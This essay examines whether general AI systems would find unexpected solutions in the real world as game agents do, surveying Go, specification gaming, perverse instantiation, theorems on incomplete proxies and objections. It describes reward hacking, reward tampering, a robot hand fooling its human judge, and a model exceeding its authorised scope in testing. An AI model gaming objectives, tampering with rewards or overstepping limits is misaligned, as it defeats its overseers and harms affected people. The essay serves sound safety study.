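# Would a general AI find unexpected solutions in the real world, as narrow agents do in games?

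## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Go players call this type of move a shoulder hit and learn from a young age to play it only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the recollection of David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, that the players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players have since adopted the idea.

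Agents in games and simulations surprise their designers fairly often, sometimes with a brilliant move and sometimes with something closer to cheating. The question is whether a system with human-level flexibility would do the same in the real world. An unexpected solution here means a way of reaching a stated goal that the people who set the goal did not foresee.

Anyone who argues from AlphaGo to a "yes" makes two inferences. The first is from narrow agents, which can do one task or a small family of tasks, to general systems, which handle many unfamiliar tasks without retraining for each. This could fail because a general system has learned a great deal about how people normally do things, and might do them the same way. The second inference is from artificial settings to the real world, and it could fail because games are much more limited. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement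 learning and games, observes that the rules of a game limit its scope, which makes it a better first object of study than reality.

### How these systems learn and act

Many of the famous surprises come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. This procedure doesn't require the agent to use human methods. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. In that time, Silver recalls, it rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with patterns nobody knew.

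The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In Go the proxy is close to perfect, because the designers want wins and the program can count them. A good proxy for housework is harder to find. In another of Dharna and colleagues' examples, a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

Trial and error takes many trials, so designers often train agents in a simulator, which is software that imitates a real process and enforces only the rules its programmers wrote.

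The closest thing to a general AI today is the language-model agent, a large language model that acts through tools such as a code runner or a browser. The model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of internet text. Developers then usually train it further on skills such as mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, the same method that produced the unexpected solutions in games.

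### Four combinations of system and setting

Crossing narrow and general with artificial and real gives four combinations, and each body of evidence falls mainly into one of them.

| | Artificial setting | Real world |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow agent** | Game-playing programs and simulated robots | Programs that control hardware or reactors, or trade in markets |
| **General system** | Language-model agents in controlled experiments and simulated institutions | Language-model agents running a shop, reaching live computer systems, or producing discoveries that others can check |

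Two of these combinations change one thing at a time. A narrow agent controlling a real reactor shows whether unexpected solutions also occur in the real world, but not whether a general system would find them. A language-model agent in a controlled experiment provides evidence about general systems, but it is unclear how much of its behaviour depends on the artificial set-up. Evidence from general systems in the real world is the most direct but also the least controlled, since nobody reruns an accident with one factor changed. Surveys of researchers don't fit in the table because they record opinions about the answer.

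Establishing both steps separately would not quite prove the conclusion. A general system might game an objective in a test, where nothing is at stake, but not in the real world, because it understands the consequences. Testing narrow agents could not reveal this difference, since they lack that understanding.

### Valid solutions, gaming, and leaving the environment

Move 37 was a valid novel solution, meaning one that the designers accept as a real success once they understand it. By contrast, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one earned its reward by flipping the red block upside down, because the reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use this case to define the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without the intended result. They also cite a boat in a racing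 game that circled to hit the same bonus targets instead of finishing the race. Many sources call such behaviour reward hacking, and the gap that makes it possible is called a loophole.

An agent can also leave the environment its designers meant it to work in, by breaking a constraint they took to be fixed. Dharna and colleagues put breaking constraints in its own category, though they say their categories overlap, while Krakovna and colleagues count the exploitation of simulator bugs as specification gaming. Separating the two is useful in practice because gaming an objective mostly affects the people who set it, who get a worthless result, while an agent that leaves its environment can affect people who never gave it a task.

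Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell valid solutions from gaming. The same ingenuity produces both, and they differ in how well the designers specified the task. For a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward, the flipped block is a good sign.

In Go, the result of the game settled the argument about Move 37, whatever the players had thought when they saw it. Most real tasks have no agreed measure like this. Suppose a scheduling system shortened one hospital's waiting list by sending patients to a less busy hospital across town. Managers might disagree about whether that was a clever solution or a dodge, and the answer depends on what the designers turn out to have wanted. Such disputes will be more common in the real world than in games, which makes real-world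 cases harder to count.

### Being able to find a solution and being disposed to use it

A system might be able to find a loophole and still leave it alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain Astra's result. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* relays OpenAI's statement that, during testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs code inside Google's browser.

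These are the company's own results, and one type of task cannot establish how a model behaves everywhere. Good conduct in one model also doesn't guarantee it in the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the comparison shows that ability and disposition can move in opposite directions. So "would a general AI find unexpected solutions?" can mean either that it is able to find them or that it would do so in the ordinary course of its work. A single well-documented case can show the first, but showing the second requires measuring how often it happens across many tasks, preferably ones that nobody designed to elicit such solutions.

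### How close current systems come to human-level flexibility

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ. *Learning to Play* describes it as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and calls the term even less well defined than AI. OpenAI's charter uses the term for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This last definition is closest to what "flexibility" means in this question, because it concerns learning unfamiliar things.

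By that standard, AI is far off, according to one influential argument. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises a 2026 paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues at New York University. Agents that learn by reinforcement tend to overfit, so shifting the colours or positions on a screen can make them fail. Planning programs like those that play chess need a fast, accurate simulation, which is unavailable for most modern video games and for the real world. Language models do badly at unfamiliar games, and when they succeed at a game, they often rely on software that people built for it. Togelius and colleagues propose a fairer test, in which a system must learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. They reason that a system that cannot cope with a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world.

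ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests part of this directly. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best model score at launch as 0.37%. ARC Prize's paper, as revised in April, gives it as 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

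The scoring makes those numbers look worse than a simple pass rate would. For each level, a model earns the square of (human actions ÷ model actions), capped at 1, so a model that takes 100 actions to solve a level where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%, not 10%. A tiny score can mean that the model failed or that it succeeded using far more actions than a human. But The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 seems simply to have failed. It scored 97.1% on a known game with hand-crafted supporting software and 0% on an unfamiliar one, as the NYU argument would predict.

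Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for Astra under two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

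Later models from three companies score at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, all from November 2026. The list does not name a harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is in line with the Provider Adapter run, so these scores should be compared with the 99.9%, not the 62.7%. Only a few developers have made this jump. The same list puts xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%.

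These results make much of the NYU argument out of date. The best language models now learn small unfamiliar games, and the Provider Adapter manages a model's memory in general rather than supplying knowledge of any one game. It is less clear whether they learn every kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on data from that genre of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning.

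Speed is a clearer weakness. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 100 generated minigames at their highest difficulty. Astra passed 75.0% of them when the game paused while it thought, and 9.0% when the game kept running. Frontier agents that were free to write code wrote programs that removed the need to watch and react in real time. If the test was meant to measure reflexes, those programs are a mild example of an unexpected solution.

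The evidence from longer games is mixed. Four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft on its Easy setting in about 27 hours, within the tens of hours that Togelius and colleagues had in mind. But Luo and colleagues note that this was a single run, and that the agents played through a code interface instead of a keyboard and mouse. Minecraft is also about as familiar as a game can be.

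Even a perfect score on unfamiliar games would not show that an AI can cope with the real world. The NYU argument is only that coping with the world requires success at such games. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize declines to claim this because its own games are closed and deterministic and do not represent the open-endedness of the world. Scores on office work support the same caution. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer Astra gains 5.2 points on the realistic tasks.

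Current models can therefore stand in for the imagined system in some settings. In turn-based work on a computer, with a definite goal and feedback after each move, the best of them learn new rules about as efficiently as people do, so their behavior there is fair evidence about a flexible system. They are a poor substitute in real-time settings and an uncertain one in long, open-ended work. The date of an experiment also matters, because even the leading models of spring 2026 scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If a model of that age or older failed to find an unexpected solution, that is weak evidence about a more flexible successor. If it did find one, the solution evidently did not require full human-level flexibility.

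## Arguments that a more general agent would find more unexpected solutions

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing (1950) treated this as an objection to the idea that machines can think. He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not calculated what to expect or had done so carelessly. He thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption that a person who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. For example, a programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do.

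The surprises Turing described came mostly from his own mistakes, such as assuming that the voltage in one place was the same as in another. They show that knowing the rules is not enough to foresee the outcome, but they don't show that the outcome will be a clever solution.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs of the time that rated each legal move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. Between games, the programs used the record of past play to shift the weights towards those associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. Wiener concluded that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

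Wiener's main worry was that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to train on a war game, since enough experience of real nuclear war would leave nobody alive. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the nation. In this example, the machine applies what it learned in an artificial setting to the real world.

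Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

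Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was arguing about where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener about whether people can tell in time what those goals will lead to. A checkers program can beat its programmer even if all its play follows from its instructions. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. Commenting on a 1952 paper of Wiener's, he called the later fears "largely unjustified", but he endorsed that paper's view that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. This view is compatible with the modern argument, which requires only a flawed objective and a good search.

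### The modern argument

Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A search for the best plan picks whatever scores highest on the stated objective, whether or not anyone had that plan in mind.
2. Designers leave some of their constraints, and some of what they care about, unstated.
3. A system with a wider range of actions and more knowledge can reach more candidate plans, including more that its designers never considered.
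4. So the more general the system, the more often its best-scoring plan will surprise the people who set the goal.

Premise 2, that designers leave something important out of the objective, is necessary only for unwelcome surprises. AlphaGo's designers left nothing important out of its objective, and Move 37 still surprised people. Premise 3 supports both inferences in the question, from narrow agents to general ones and from games to the real world, because a general system has more knowledge than a narrow one and the real world offers more actions than a game.

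Premise 1 describes how trial-and-error training works. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says AlphaGo's self-play consists of many "micro discoveries". The system keeps any variation that works, familiar or not, and builds on it, millions of times.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that when an objective is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may still produce roughly the intended result because it cannot find the intricate alternative that a strong one would. An objective that has worked for years could therefore fail when someone improves the algorithm.

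### What happens to the things designers leave out

Premise 2 has a close parallel in economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both must turn their goals into something that can guide another agent's behaviour. Contracts are routinely incomplete because the drafters make mistakes, because some terms are hard to enforce, and because thinking of everything takes too much effort. AI designers have similar problems, and they also make assumptions without noticing them, so they leave out constraints that would matter if those assumptions were false. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the designers of a traffic-routing system might assume that the road network's software has no security flaws, and a clever enough agent might discover that it does.

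Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained in 2014 why such omissions can be harmful. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the result may be very bad for them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this point. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person always wants more of each. A robot optimises a proxy that counts only J of them (J < L). A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible, and C rises with every attribute, so having more of one eventually means having less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

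The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is one:

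- For every level of utility u, the set of possible states in which the person gets at least u is compact. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's true utility down to or below any given level. This holds for every choice of the J attributes and for any algorithm that optimises the proxy fully. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy and a path of optimisation along which true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the compactness condition, meaning that the more of an attribute people already have, the less they gain from spending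 further resources on it, with the gain shrinking towards zero.

One example of the model is a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents limits on users' attention and screen space. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement, the best-scoring feed has about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. Because the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, true utility rises for a while as the system optimizes the proxy, then falls below where it began.

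The loss in this example is limited because the constraint contains squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The unlimited losses in the theorem require a constraint under which every further cut continues to free resources, and it is not obvious how many real situations have one.

Suppose an agent's objective is a proxy that omits some of what a person cares about. If the agent can't affect the omitted things, and the proxy weighs the rest as the person would, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is roughly true of a Go program, which can affect hardly anything its designers care about except the game. With a wider range of actions, the same kind of optimiser could affect the omitted things too, so a higher score on the same objective would no longer guarantee a real gain.

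People can also keep revising the proxy so that it always counts the attributes they care about most at that moment. In the model, this guarantees improvement only while some attributes matter more than others, and only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. The last condition of this proof corresponds to Wiener's worry about time scales.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is valuable only as a step towards something else. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns an average of M/20 for as long as the agent stays, which is a higher average than it would get by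 going on to the real goal. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore never goes on. Like the theorem about omitted attributes, this proves that a small error in an objective can lead to a very bad outcome, but it does not show how often real objectives contain such errors.

### More actions and more knowledge

Much of the vocabulary for premise 3 comes from Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI safety. *Rich domain*, an Arbital page copied to the Alignment Forum, gives two conditions for a domain to be rich relative to human intelligence. The domain's search space must be too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and people must not be able to easily use its known mechanics to rule out an event as impossible or a goal as unreachable. The page ranks domains from abstract tic-tac-toe up to the real world. It places tic-tac-toe played in the real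 world above abstract Go, even though a child can master the rules of tic-tac-toe.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists unexpected ways to win a real game of chess: choosing moves that exploit the opponent's psychology, annoying the opponent, offering a bribe of candy, switching pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A program that can only output legal moves can exploit the opponent's psychology, but it cannot bribe anyone, switch pieces or touch the cameras. There are many more such options because most things in the world interact with many others.

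Some interactions are unusable, though, so counting every interaction overstates the number of workable plans. According to the same page, a pebble thrown on Earth exerts some pull on the Moon, but an AI presumably could not isolate any effect it could control. It is plausible that almost all real domains are rich, but nobody has measured how many are.

In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not reach out and knock over the board. The richness of the domain also matters. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can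 only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, so greater intelligence adds nothing.

In the strong form of this argument, the agent knows facts that people don't. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because seeing why it works requires physics that nobody knew yet. This is probably the best argument for expecting general systems to surprise people more than narrow ones do. A narrow agent is limited to what it can discover within its task, while a general one can use facts from chemistry, law or psychology that its designers never connected with the task.

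But Yudkowsky also observes that an agent can be less capable than a person overall and still be unpredictable, if it searches a part of the solution space that people find hard to handle. He thinks this is true of most anecdotes about surprising algorithms. If so, they are weaker evidence about general systems than they seem, because a system that has learned from human writing may search the same parts of the space that humans do.

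Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI and connects it with results in the theory of computation. One is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. Such results support Turing's point that nobody can foresee everything a program will do, but they give little support to premise 3 because they hold for programs in general, including ones with no intelligence.

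### Unforeseen maxima and perverse instantiation

Arbital uses the term "unforeseen maximum" for what goes wrong when the premises combine. In the example from Alignment Forum's *unforeseen maximum*, someone tells an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The person never considered that the AI could turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a similar failure "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. His imagined AI paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles when told to make them smile, and implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains when told to make them happy.

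Bostrom's second attempt fails much as the first did, a pattern Arbital calls "nearest unblocked strategy". If a designer adds a penalty to rule out one bad plan, the next-best plan will often be a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

At a conference in 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the best goal for an AI would be to keep improving its compression of the data it receives, which he expected to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that an AI could score higher by building a device that encrypts very regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. According to Arbital, people miss such options because they only look for high-scoring plans that they also consider good. But Yudkowsky did think of this one, so another person looking for flaws in a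 goal can find at least some unexpected solutions in advance.

An unforeseen maximum may also stay hidden during development, when the AI has fewer options, which Arbital calls a context disaster. A system that can only write text to a test screen cannot build smiley faces, so the fact that it built none is weak evidence of what it would do with a factory. This is a reason to expect some surprises to appear only in the real world, where the argument from games is usually thought to be weakest.

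All these examples assume a very capable system that pursues its objective to the limit. The Arbital page mentions designs that would not do this. A system that uses "mild optimisation" accepts a good enough score instead of pushing for the maximum, and an imitation-based agent tries to act as a particular person would. Both designs weaken premise 1, so whether it holds depends partly on what developers choose to build.

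### Trying many plans, or knowing where to look

A calculation shows how knowledge can replace trial and error. Suppose a share p of candidate plans are loopholes and a system tries n plans at random. Its chance of finding at least one loophole is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of plans that are loopholes (p) | Plans tried (n) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10 million | Over 99.99% |
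| One in a million | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |

The first row resembles a narrow agent in a simulator, which has no information about where loopholes are but can try so many plans that it finds one. In the second row, the same agent acts in the real world, where each attempt takes time and money, and it almost certainly finds no loophole. If agents found unexpected solutions in games only because games allow so many attempts, they would find few outside games.

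The third row applies to general systems. A system that has read about software bugs, tax shelters or the history of cheating draws on that knowledge when it picks plans. If this raises the share of loopholes among the plans it considers to 1%, it will probably find one within 100 tries.

The values of p are invented, and the formula treats each try as independent. A system that keeps proposing variants of one idea gets less from each try than the formula implies. Knowledge could also lower p if the system has mainly learned how people normally do the task. And a system could find a loophole without using it.

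The number of tries can also rise after a system leaves the simulator. If 10,000 copies of a system each tried 100 plans, they would make a million tries. Even if each try had only a one-in-a-million chance of finding a loophole, the chance that at least one copy found one would be 63%. The true figure would be lower because copies of the same model tend to produce similar plans, but a surprise somewhere in a large deployment is still much more likely than a surprise in any given task.

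### From games to tax law and markets

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, applied this reasoning to human institutions in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He defines a hack as anything a system's rules allow but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Tax codes and financial markets have hacks, just as computers do, and accountants and lawyers already make a living finding them. Schneier expects AI to find them faster and on a larger scale, and to follow more complicated chains of rules than a person would have the patience for.

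He also expects AI to lack the shared understanding that makes people rule out some options. A human engineer told to maximise a car's performance while passing an emissions test would know that software to detect the test was cheating. Volkswagen's engineers built such software anyway. An AI with the same instructions might design the same thing without realising that this was cheating.

This argument rests mostly on premises 2 and 3, since laws leave a great deal unstated and contain more combinations of rules than anyone can check. Schneier thought most human institutions would be protected for a while because they run on ambiguous language and context, which are hard to turn into an objective and feedback for an AI. Games suit AI better because their rules are explicit and a computer can score the result at once. He expected finance to be exposed first, because its rules are already easy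 to express as algorithms. He also noted that lawmakers could use the same tools to find loopholes before passing a law.

Language models have since weakened part of this protection, because they can read a tax code without anyone first turning it into a formal game. But the lack of feedback remains. A tax scheme with no apparent flaws may still fail in court years later.

### Which premises are open to test

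For a program that explicitly maximises a score, premise 1 is true almost by definition. For a language-model agent, it is an empirical claim, because the agent learned partly by imitating people and may not search for the highest score at all. Later training with reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards searching for it, but how far has to be tested by experiment.

Nearly everyone accepts that designers leave things unstated, but the argument depends on how often an omission changes which plan comes out best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not establish how often this happens for any actual task, because it assumes that the robot optimises fully and can trade every omitted attribute for one that the objective includes.

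Part of premise 3 is mathematically true, because adding options can never lower the best available score. But the old plan may remain the best, or the designers may also have thought of the new best plan. Whether extra knowledge turns up plans that people missed is an empirical question, which researchers can test by giving weaker and stronger models the same tasks with the same loopholes. The result could go either way, because a system that knows enough to find a loophole may also know enough to see that nobody wanted it used.

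## Arguments that the real world leaves less room, and the replies

The real world may not offer a clever agent more usable options than a game does, although the case for more surprises assumes that it does. Kasparov (2017), the former chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer, observed that chess has strict rules and a clear goal, while business, education and investing have no such framework. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar point in *Google DeepMind’s new Video Game AI*, after a DeepMind program learned to play 49 Atari games. A program in such a constrained domain can ignore much that any real-world AI must pay attention to, and its engineers can tune it for games of that type. An agent that finds odd strategies in Atari games might therefore find none in a hospital.

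That worry is too general to test, so it helps to split it into five narrower objections.

### Reality has no simulator bugs

Some well-known surprises depend on software errors. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They raise the objection that such cases look irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs. A warehouse robot can't pass through a solid floor or gain energy from a rounding error, so it can't use this class of tricks.

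Krakovna and colleagues reply that the agent exploited the designers' false assumption about the simulator's physics, and that this assumption, rather than the bug, was the underlying problem. Designers of real systems make false assumptions too. In the traffic example, they assume that the routing software has no flaws to exploit, probably because the possibility never occurred to them. Krakovna and colleagues expect more such oversights as tasks grow too complex for people to consider every detail.

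The real world also has a loophole that a sealed simulator lacks, because the agent may be able to change its own task specification. The specification exists physically, as a reward function stored on a computer or as preferences in someone's head. The traffic system could raise its score by giving drivers useful directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between the two. They call manipulating an objective "reward tampering", and their extreme case is an AI that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

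One of their cases falls between simulation and reality. A simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging it. The trick worked because a real person was judging from a flat image, so a real hand in front of a camera could exploit it just as well.

The real world has loopholes too, and learning systems have found some in physical hardware as well as in software. But the objection is right that they are smaller than the loopholes in simulators. A simulator bug can give an agent something physically impossible, such as free energy, which a flaw in traffic software can't do. The traffic example is also hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often false assumptions matter in practice.

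### A flexible system would understand what was meant

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting time until the future matches what its user specified. As a safety measure, any future in which the user presses the device's Regret Button gets a huge negative value. The user reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it, so this future scores very well.

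The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thinks fears of this sort rest on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that interpreting a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to add. In his view, an AI smart enough to rewire human brains would hardly misunderstand an instruction to "make people happy." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument in the *New York Times* in 2019, doubting that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack common sense.

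Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, gave a more detailed version in 2014. Suppose an AI whose goal is human happiness decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. It has a vast amount of evidence, including people's protests, that this is not what anyone meant by happiness. An AI that ignored so much evidence on this subject would presumably ignore evidence on others too, and it would make too many mistakes to become powerful.

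Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, had answered this argument a year earlier in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". An AI could understand exactly what its designers meant and still pursue what they specified, because understanding a goal is different from having it. The designers have to build in the goal before the system is clever enough to understand what they mean. Working that out later would give it no reason to change its goal. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and many use contraception anyway.

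If Bensinger is right, the AI with the dopamine drip might agree that nobody wants the drip and install it anyway, so it need not be incompetent.

Much of this debate assumed goals that programmers write by hand. A language model receives its instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with the same knowledge it uses for everything else, which is closer to what Pinker describes. But its later training still rewards a proxy, and the behaviour that earns the reward may differ from the behaviour the instructions describe. People disagree about what such training produces. It might be an agent that looks for whatever makes the software most likely to get written and is willing to consider anything, or it might be one with trained habits of good programming that never thinks of drastic measures.

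An experiment could help decide between these views. Researchers could give a system a task with a loophole, then ask it separately whether the people who set the task would want the loophole used. If systems that answer correctly almost never use the loophole, Pinker's view holds in practice. If they often use it anyway, understanding what people want is not enough to prevent this behavior. A better experiment would compare one model before and after a round of reinforcement learning. If its answers stayed the same but it used the loophole more, its motivation probably changed. OpenAI's scope test hints that understanding is not enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol often failed it and Astra never did, though Sol, the earlier model, could presumably understand the limits too.

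Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet and reach a conclusion like Pinker's from a different starting point. In a passage quoted in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, and that a system that took commands too literally would fail in those settings. This is a claim about how organisations deploy technology, so it could be true even if Bensinger is right about minds.

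The reply is that organisations have already given AI access to consequential decisions, as in the US armed forces' use of AI. That doesn't quite answer the claim, because those systems may have passed earlier tests. A better answer is Arbital's point about context disasters, that early tests catch only the loopholes available at that stage.

### Real trials are slow, costly and watched

A Go program can lose a million games without harming anyone. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that the external world limits the speed of AI development. As Cotra summarises Narayanan's view, developers have to test a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent in real conditions so that it meets failures it can learn from. Collecting that data takes time, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects while the system still has bugs.

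Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester listed nine obstacles of this kind in a 2019 paper on real-world reinforcement learning. An agent may have to learn from fixed records of past behaviour, or from only a few trials of its own. It may have to obey safety constraints while learning. Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, and operators often want to understand what the system is doing. This last requirement especially limits strange strategies, because an operator is likely to stop one that looks like a fault.

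The earlier formula for random search, 1 − (1 − p)^n, treats failures as free. Suppose instead that each failed try has a chance q of ending the whole attempt, because the money runs out, something breaks or a supervisor steps in. The system gets another try only if the last one failed without ending the attempt, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding the chances of succeeding on the first try, the second and so on gives:

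P = p × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If 1% of plans are loopholes, a system with 100 tries has a 63% chance of finding one. If each failure also has a 5% chance of ending the attempt, the chance of success falls to about 17%. Allowing more tries barely helps, because the attempt almost always ends before the system can use them.

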